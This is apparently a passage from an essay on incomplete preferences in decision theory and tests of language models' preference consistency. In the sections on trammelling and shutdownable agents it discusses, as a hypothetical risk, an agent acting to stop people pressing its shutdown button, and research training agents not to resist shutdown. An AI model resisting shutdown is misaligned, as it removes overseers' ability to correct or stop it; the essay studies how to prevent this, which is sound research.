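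Evidence also shrinks a set of hypotheses. When the patient wakes up, the doctor can ask them to choose between M and L(0.5), and each further question narrows the range of possible values for M. A patient with a real gap may reply that they cannot rank the two, and more questions may not change this. Their choices can also rule out a single fixed utility. If they choose M over L(0.6) one day and L(0.4) over M the next, the value of M would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. A gap permits both choices, but so does a change of taste or a careless mistake, so the pattern is stronger evidence of a gap if it recurs over a short period.

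A gap in someone's preferences can also close even if they had no true utility to discover. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several reasons why people leave a comparison unresolved: the options may be unclear, working out the answer may take too long or cost too much, or the person may not have thought of all the options. With more thought, such a person could form a new preference.

### Committees with vetoes

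In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argues against treating every gap in an agent's preferences as a hidden preference. His example is an agent that likes pepperoni and mushrooms on pizza, and likes having both best. It won't swap either topping for the other. A single utility function that respects the agent's strict preferences must still rank one topping above the other or make them equal. Wentworth thinks the agent may prefer to keep whichever it has. A two-member committee behaves this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto a swap.

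Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that this gives a theoretical basis for thinking that human minds contain many negotiating subagents. The mathematics gives the second claim little support. His options involve no probabilities, and we have seen that every preorder on such options has a multi-utility representation whose functions take only the values 0 and 1. A committee can therefore be constructed mathematically whatever mechanism produced the preferences. Wentworth left uncertainty for later work. The 2004 theorem covers lotteries with known probabilities, but it requires independence and continuity, which don't follow from the absence of cycles.

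Keeping what one has is also an extra assumption, because the unanimity formula does not include what the agent currently holds. Someone who cannot rank M and L(0.5) might swap them freely or toss a coin. A veto on every unranked swap is a rule for choosing between options the agent cannot rank, like the cautious rule that makes people slow to buy and sell.

The committee's members can be read as real parts of an agent when we already know that those parts exist, as in a market. Nate Soares reconstructs Wentworth's argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Alice cares more about peppers and Bob about mushrooms, and the market price is three peppers for a mushroom. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market accepts, and if Bob does, it refuses. The price is the same in both cases, so we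 can't predict the response without knowing how wealth is divided.

### Two trades

Refusing every unranked trade can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an AI agent has two utility functions and is about to receive one of two offers, each with probability one half. Trade S would change the two utilities by −1 and +3, and trade T would change them by +3 and −1. The agent does not rank either trade against refusing it. Before the offer arrives, the agent can choose among four plans.

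| Plan | Expected change in first utility | Expected change in second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only S | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept only T | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept whichever arrives | 1 | 1 |

A two-member committee that vetoes each trade as it arrives gets nothing, even though both members would expect to gain by agreeing in advance to accept whichever trade comes. Suppose the trade will either gain Alice a million dollars and lose Bob one dollar, or do the reverse. Soares argues that capable people would agree in advance to accept either trade, even if they couldn't make side payments. With side payments, they can also turn some sets of trades into a certain gain for both. Suppose they receive two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. If they accept both and Alice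 gives Bob a pepper, each ends up one pepper better off.

Both members gain however their utilities are rescaled. Rescaling does matter to which deal they should make, since one member does better if they accept only S and the other does better if they accept only T. Soares concedes that the utilities alone don't settle the choice, and that the members also need a shared idea of a fair division.

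However, the argument works without assuming that the members bargain. Accepting whichever trade arrives is a lottery with a higher expected utility than refusing under both functions, so by the unanimity formula the agent strictly prefers this plan. When S or T arrives, accepting it is unranked against refusing it, so the agent can carry out the plan without going against any preference. Two people would need a binding deal, because if S arrives, the first person loses by accepting and would rather back out.

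One could still deny that the plan is better. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Harvey Lederman defends Negative Dominance, the axiom that one lottery can be strictly better than another only if some outcome of the first is strictly better than some outcome of the second. Preferring the plan of accepting whichever trade arrives over refusing violates this axiom, because neither S nor T is better than refusing. So does preferring a coin toss between the apple and the pear over the biscuit. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and suggests developing a theory that gives up independence. The theorems about sets of expected utilities would not apply to such a theory.

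The offer is harder to refuse when it is repeated. If the agent accepts a hundred independent offers of this kind, both utilities rise with a probability above 99.999%. Negative Dominance allows the agent to prefer accepting all hundred, since some possible totals are better than not trading. Fifty trades of each kind, for example, would raise both utilities by 100. But defenders of Negative Dominance must then explain why an agent should accept a hundred offers and have no preference for accepting one.

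### The money pump

The best-known argument that gaps are irrational is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Ruth Chang suggested one for gaps in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose the patient holds L(0.51). Swapping it for M is permissible because the two are unranked, and so is then swapping M for L(0.50), because those two are also unranked. The patient ends up with L(0.50) but could have kept L(0.51), which is strictly better.

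In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley responds to a common argument in AI safety that any agent which does not maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, so sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examines the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

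Thornley points out that the patient's preferences never require either swap in the money pump. The patient can avoid the loss by following a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, a patient who has given up L(0.51) for M then keeps M.

The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it gives up x for a choice between y and z. An agent that plans ahead does this only if at least one of y and z is not worse than x. If z is worse than x, the policy requires y. Choosing y would go against the agent's preferences only if z were strictly better than y. But then, by transitivity, y would also be worse than x, and the agent would not have given up x.

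Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Defenders of his view can still object that Thornley's policy makes the choice between M and L(0.50) depend on a lottery that is no longer available. Two patients with the same preferences and options may choose differently because one of them once held L(0.51). This will seem odd to anyone who thinks a rational choice depends only on what is still possible. The objection is reasonable if the question is what rationality requires, as it is for Gustafsson. It matters less for predicting what capable AI agents will do, because the policy prevents losses without making the agent give up anything it cares about.

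### Does a good plan put weights on the members?

Sami Petersen develops a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent compares whole plans, keeps those that are acceptable at the time, and picks any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another plan it kept. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even under uncertainty. This holds if the agent works backwards from its predicted later choices. It also holds if the agent makes a fresh plan at each step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

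Petersen was answering Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. In the discussion below the post, Petersen says their argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps its default option unless it prefers something else. That agent would refuse both S and T, but an agent that compares plans would not.

But comparing plans may reintroduce weights. If the first utility has weight w and the second 1 − w, accepting whichever trade arrives has the highest weighted sum when w is between 0.25 and 0.75. Accepting only S is best when w is lower, and accepting only T is best when w is higher. No weights make refusing both the best plan. So every undominated plan in this example maximises some weighted sum, although each plan determines only a range of weights.

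This isn't true of every set of plans. Suppose a trade on Monday would change the two utilities by +1 and −3, and another on Tuesday would change them by −0.5 and +1. Accepting both changes them by +0.5 and −2. None of the other three plans is better, because each is worse by one of the utilities. Yet no weights justify accepting both, because Monday's trade is worth accepting only if w is at least 3/4, and Tuesday's only if w is at most 2/3. If the agent can toss a coin, it can do better by accepting Monday's trade only on heads and always refusing Tuesday's, which gives expected changes of +0.5 and −1.5. As with menus of lotteries, we can be sure that an undominated plan maximises a weighted sum only when the agent can also choose mixtures of plans.

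Repetition can have the same effect as the coin. Suppose both trades come up every week and their effects add up. If an agent accepts at least one Monday trade and two Tuesday trades, refusing those three instead would have left its first utility the same and made its second higher by 1. So an agent that plans ahead can hardly ever combine choices that need different weights. It has to apply roughly the same weights throughout the plan, though it doesn't have to start with any particular ones.

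The weights can still differ between plans the agent makes on separate occasions. Petersen gives an example of two menus that no single complete ranking fits, and we can adapt it to the patient. Let M+ be M with a 1% chance of B mixed in. From L(0.50), L(0.51) and M, the patient may choose L(0.51) or M. A complete ranking could allow both choices only by making them equally good. From L(0.51), M and M+, the patient may choose L(0.51) or M+. But if L(0.51) and M were equally good, M+ would be better than both, and the patient would have to choose it. The gap therefore affects what the patient may do, even though we could explain each choice on its own with suitable weights.

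We can always find a complete ranking if we let it depend on the agent's whole history. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's past actions as well as the state of the world. Thornley's policy then maximises a function that is 1 for every history in which the agent has followed the policy and 0 for all others. We can construct such a function for any policy, so we learn almost nothing about how an agent will behave from the fact that it maximises some utility function of this kind.

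### Do the gaps survive planning?

Whether planning closes gaps matters for Thornley's proposal about shutting down AI systems. He wants to train agents that have gaps between courses of events in which they are shut down at different times, so that they won't spend resources on causing or preventing a shutdown. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the danger that repeated choices gradually make such an agent behave as if its preferences were complete.

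Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows which decisions are coming. It may choose any of several plans at the start, and following one of them doesn't mean it preferred that one. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may pick the hay at random. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer the hay.

Wentworth objects in the same discussion that this only moves the problem to the start. After choosing a plan, the agent acts as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan. If nobody presses the shutdown button in that plan, the agent might stop people from pressing it. Petersen answers that the proposal needs an agent that doesn't mind shifting probability between different shutdown times, that the gaps provide this, and that Thornley adds further requirements to keep the agent from interfering with the button.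 The recurring trades support Wentworth's view on the narrower question of behaviour, since fixed weights could explain almost everything the agent does while carrying out a single long plan. Whether the agent leaves the button alone would then depend mainly on Thornley's further requirements.

A gap can also disappear from an agent's choices because of later options. Suppose the patient must choose between L(0.50) and M, and can afterwards exchange M for L(0.51). A patient who plans ahead always takes M first, despite having no preference for M over L(0.50), because L(0.51) is then available and is strictly better than L(0.50). Another participant in the discussion worries that an agent might likewise choose shutdown as a step towards something it wants. Petersen replies that the patient may still end up with either M or L(0.51), so the choice between those two remains open.

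Petersen proves that trammelling is limited when the agent faces decisions it did not foresee. If the new decisions involve only the old options, no trammelling occurs. If they bring new options, Petersen divides all the options into classes, so that options are comparable within a class but not across classes. The agent can then always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes.

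The division into classes requires comparability to be transitive, and for preferences like the patient's it usually is not. M, L(0.50) and L(0.51) form two classes, with M in a class of its own. But suppose we add L(0.20), which is worse than all three. It is comparable to both M and L(0.50), although those two are not comparable to each other. A single option that is clearly worse than the rest is therefore enough to make the guarantee inapplicable.

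## What would it take to fit a set of utilities to an AI system?

Petersen's results apply to an agent whose preferences we already know. For a real AI system, we have only a finite list of choices or answers. From that list, we have to work out which utilities fit and whether a pair the data leave unranked is a real gap in the system's preferences.

### Turning comparisons into constraints

Suppose a system ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q. By the unanimity formula, every utility function u in its set must satisfy

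Σ u(x)(p(x) − q(x)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. We know the probabilities, so this is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. Each comparison adds an inequality, and the functions that meet them all form the largest set that fits the data. Nau shows that finitely many comparisons leave a convex polytope, which is a region with flat faces, once we fix the utilities of a best and a worst outcome. The patient's interval from 0.3 to 0.7 is a simple example.

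A new ranking r ≽ s follows from the data exactly when every function in this region agrees with it. To check, we look for a function that fits all the answers but gives r a lower expected utility than s. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly:

minimise Σ u(x)(r(x) − s(x)),

subject to one inequality for each answer, and with every u(x) between −1 and 1 so that the minimum is finite. The function that is 0 everywhere fits any answers, so the minimum is never above zero. If it is exactly zero, the answers imply r ≽ s. If it is negative, the program has found a utility function that fits the answers and ranks s above r.

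The patient said that M is at least as good as L(0.3) and that L(0.7) is at least as good as M. If W has utility 0 and B has utility 1, the utility of M minus that of L(0.6) can be anything from −0.3 to 0.1, so these two answers don't imply a ranking of M and L(0.6) in either direction. If the patient also ranked M at least as high as L(0.65), M ≽ L(0.6) would follow without a further question.

The same method exposes contradictions, such as choosing M over L(0.6) one day and L(0.4) over M the next. Real data usually contain some of these conflicts, so we have to let some inequalities fail and keep the failures as small or as few as possible.

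We learn little about the set of utilities from comparisons between sure outcomes. If we know only that B is better than M and M is better than W, and we set the utility of W to 0 and B to 1, the utility of M can be anywhere between 0 and 1. We need lotteries to narrow the range, but most experiments on AI systems compare only sure outcomes.

### A gap or an unasked question?

The patient may have a ranking of M and L(0.6) that nobody has asked about. A question that tests for this has to allow four answers, "M", "the lottery", "equally good" and "I cannot rank them". If it allows only the first two, it cannot reveal a gap in the patient's preferences.

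If the patient answers "I cannot rank them", the set contains at least one utility function that values M above 0.6 and at least one that values it below. This restricts the set as a whole, not each function separately. Rankings therefore limit how large the set can be, and refusals to rank limit how small. If the patient cannot rank M against either L(0.4) or L(0.6), the lower end of the range for M lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and the upper end between 0.6 and 0.7.

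An AI system may choose an option even when it should choose neither. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3% of the time. These problems had correct answers and did not test the models' own preferences. Still, a system's never refusing to rank two options is weak evidence that its preferences are complete.

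Small improvements can be used to test for incomplete preferences without relying on refusals. As with people, the test is most convincing if the system has no consistent preference between M and the lottery L(q) over a wide range of q, but consistently prefers L(0.61) to L(0.60).

We can also offer repeated choices from different menus. The patient may choose either option from M and L(0.50). If we add L(0.51), the patient may still choose M but will never choose L(0.50). This pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistent choice. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Eliaz and Ok (2006) weakened that axiom so that incomplete preferences can explain such choices.

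However, repeated choices can distinguish a gap in preferences from a tie, but not from a changing preference. This is a particular problem with language models, which usually generate text by random sampling, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

### Why reward models have no gaps

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each response i a score θᵢ and sets

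probability of choosing i over j = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

The reward model gives each response one number, so it either ranks one of any two responses higher or scores them as equal. It would do this even if the people who supplied the data could not rank half of the pairs. The data usually don't show these gaps, because people have to choose one response from each pair.

Suppose the patient always chooses L(0.51) over L(0.50), but tosses a coin when choosing between M and either lottery. No scores can reproduce this, because M would need the same score as both lotteries, while the two lotteries' scores would have to be far apart. If we fit the formula to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it predicts that the patient chooses L(0.51) over L(0.50) only 82% of the time. It also predicts that the patient chooses L(0.51) over M, and M over L(0.50), 68% of the time each, although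 the patient has no preference in either comparison.

Language models choose their answers by a similar formula. A model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the scores determine the probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is equivalent to maximising a utility with random noise added. So if we ask a model to answer "A" or "B", either one answer has a higher score or the two tie. A gap in the model's preferences can show up only in a pattern of answers to different prompts, or if the prompt allows the model to decline.

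### Experiments on completeness

The best-known study of language models' preferences is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which outcome the model would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated most questions ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility with random noise to the answers. Larger models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness.

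However, decisiveness under forced choice does not test completeness. A patient with a gap could answer every forced question by valuing M at 0.5, and so seem perfectly decisive. The same problem affects *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), in which a single fitted ranking predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% across seven models and four subjects. This is good evidence that one ranking can summarise the forced choices, but the models may have had no preference between some of the options. Buchanan and Foster's completeness index is an even weaker test. It measures the probability that a model answers with one of the labels it was offered, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score.

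*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) came closer to a real test by allowing 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the models compared 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, these two options made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. But those percentages combine ties with possible gaps in the model's preferences. "Depends" may not indicate a gap either, because a model could clearly prefer truthfulness to privacy in some situations and privacy to truthfulness in others.

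Mahajan and colleagues also found that forced rankings can be misleading. They compared each model's ranking of the values with its forced choices in moral dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to rank every pair of values. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank a pair and the researchers used only the pairs it ranked. The rankings it gave only when forced were apparently poor predictors of its choices in the dilemmas.

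### Order effects

Mazeika and colleagues found that some models choose "A" whichever option comes first. For example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when offered a car or $3,000. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that always choosing "A" is how the model expresses indifference. As support, they show that the fitted utilities predict choices better after averaging the two orders, which turns these answers into even odds.

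The car example is equally consistent with a gap in preferences. The patient would also choose M over a poor enough lottery, choose a good enough lottery over M, and have no preference in between. Averaging the two orders would help in either case, because neither option is preferred in a gap either. Slightly improving one option could distinguish indifference from a gap. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still chose "A" in both orders when the car was compared with $3,100 and with $3,500, but always preferred $3,100 to $3,000, that would suggest a gap.

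Other order effects are harder to explain as either ties or gaps. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. In 26 of 30 cases (five models at six levels), reversing the order of the options changed the model's ranking of the principles or the way its choices failed to form one. One reversal moved a principle from the top of Grok's ranking to second from the bottom. A preference relation has to rank the options themselves, so a system whose ranking changes with their position has no single relation for the theorems to represent.

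### Experiments on transitivity

The theorems require transitivity, though not completeness. In Mazeika and colleagues' data, the chance that three outcomes form a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Buchanan and Foster report nearly perfect transitivity when models chose between investments described by their average return and risk.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a less favourable result for seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four subjects: jokes, whom a runaway car should hit, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Chawla and colleagues tested whether the choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as it makes either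 of those choices. Nearly all the models violated the condition in every subject by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

A transitive but incomplete preference can also violate strong stochastic transitivity. The patient who tosses a coin when M is involved always chooses L(0.51) over L(0.50) and chooses L(0.50) over M half the time. The condition requires the patient always to choose L(0.51) over M, but the patient does so only half the time. The result is therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise for every item, but not against a preorder.

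A cycle in forced choices need not violate transitivity. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If the model ranked these people, its ranking was not transitive. But if it had no ranking of the three, each forced choice could go either way, and the choices could form a cycle without violating transitivity. To test whether an incomplete preference is transitive, we have to let the system decline to choose and look for cycles among the rankings it still gives.

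Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings and uses one at random for each answer. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. Such a mixture resembles a set of utilities, but it assigns each ranking a probability, which the unanimity formula does not. Mixtures also appeared on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in some rankings and 41st in another. Those rankings reflect confusion about a fact, so finding several rankings does not show that a model has several sets of values.

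Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures. Of their 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model had to follow it at least half the time on each pair, but only 8 did when the threshold was 90%. Thirteen fitted a mixture of rankings. But the two groups used different tests. Chawla and colleagues compared how well mixtures and single rankings predict new choices, whereas Wasson and colleagues checked whether any mixture could produce the probabilities they observed. Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can mislead. When they averaged each model's choices over all levels of severity and both orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For three of those four, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

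These results may understate how consistent models can be. Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and read the probabilities of the first token, and Buchanan and Foster also used models without reasoning. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models satisfy the axioms of expected utility more often when they reason before answering. But their overall score combines completeness with transitivity, continuity and independence, so a system with a gap in its preferences would lose points even if it satisfied everything that the multi-utility theorems require.

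### Independence and continuity

Testing independence requires lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues included some, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable, both for these lotteries and for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as which party will win an election. This is evidence for independence, but the test assumes that a single utility function describes the model, and it does not show whether mixing a third lottery into two unranked options leaves them unranked, which independence also requires.

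Forced choices can make independence appear to fail when it holds, as we saw in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) discusses a similar pattern, the Allais paradox, which most theorists interpret as a violation of independence. Isaac Levi proposed in 1986 that the options are unranked. We cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. If a language model shows the Allais pattern, we should check whether it would decline to rank the options if allowed to before we conclude that the theorems do not apply to it.

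Buchanan and Foster test continuity by gradually changing an investment from worse to better than a fixed alternative and checking that at some point the model is equally likely to choose either. The patient who tosses a coin inside the gap passes this test at every q between 0.3 and 0.7. The theorems require rankings to be preserved in the limit. No finite set of answers can refute that condition, so the test does not bear on it.

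### Testing choices against a given set

Sometimes we already have a set of utilities and want to know whether someone's choices are consistent with it. *Revealed Convex Preference*, which John Quah and Rui Tang released in October 2026, provides a way to test this for lotteries over money. The analyst supplies a preorder with a multi-utility representation, such as stochastic dominance, and a finite list of choices. The test determines whether some complete preference agrees with both and is convex, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two. Expected utility and the cautious rule based on the lowest certainty equivalent both satisfy this condition.

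The same reasoning applies to the patient. Let G be a coin toss between M and L(0.52), which is worth 0.41 under u1 and 0.61 under u2. The patient's preorder leaves G unranked against both M and L(0.50), so it is consistent with a strict preference for either one over G. But the two preferences together fail the test, because convexity would then make a coin toss between M and L(0.50) better than G. That toss is worth only 0.40 under u1 and 0.60 under u2, so the preorder ranks it below G.

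For a finite list of strict choices, the test needs at most one round for each lottery the person chose. Quah and Tang applied it to existing data on people's choices between lotteries. Requiring convexity ruled out nothing further when preferences had to respect first-order stochastic dominance, but it ruled out more when they had to respect second-order dominance. The same test could check whether an AI system's choices respect a set of utilities that its designer supplied. It can't reveal gaps in the system's preferences, because it checks whether a complete preference could explain the choices.

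### Specifying a set as the objective

So far, the set has described a system's existing preferences. A designer could instead choose a set and make it the system's objective. If the designer writes down the utility functions directly, the ranking those functions define satisfies transitivity and independence, so the designer doesn't need a theorem to show that a set exists.

The theorem is more useful to a designer who starts from rankings, who can use it to check whether they are consistent. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to treat M as at least as good as L(0.65), but to leave the choice between M and L(0.6) to the patient. No set of utilities allows both, because any function that values M at 0.65 or more ranks it above L(0.6). The linear program would detect the conflict, and the hospital would have to decide which instruction to drop.

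Researchers have already trained models towards a single utility. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, with six citizens voting on each question. If the citizens split four to two, the unanimity formula leaves the options unranked, but the model is trained to choose the majority's option two thirds of the time, which removes the gap in the assembly's ranking.

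*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) makes a philosophical case for allowing gaps in preferences. It argues that a utility function fails to account for the possibility that some human values cannot be weighed against one another, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained agents to have preferential gaps. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could delay their own shutdown by pressing a button. The reward depended on how many coins an agent collected compared with the most it could have collected before the same shutdown time, and it fell when the agent kept choosing the same shutdown time over a series of rounds. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to vary their shutdown times at random.

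Random choice alone could also come from indifference, but an indifferent agent that valued coins would switch to whichever shutdown time offered more of them. This reward gives the agents no reason to switch, because it never compares coin totals across shutdown times. It therefore encourages the pattern that the small-improvement test detects, in which agents prefer more coins for a given shutdown time but don't choose between different times based on extra coins. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour in very simple agents. Language models are a harder case, since their training usually includes a reward model that scores every response on a single scale.
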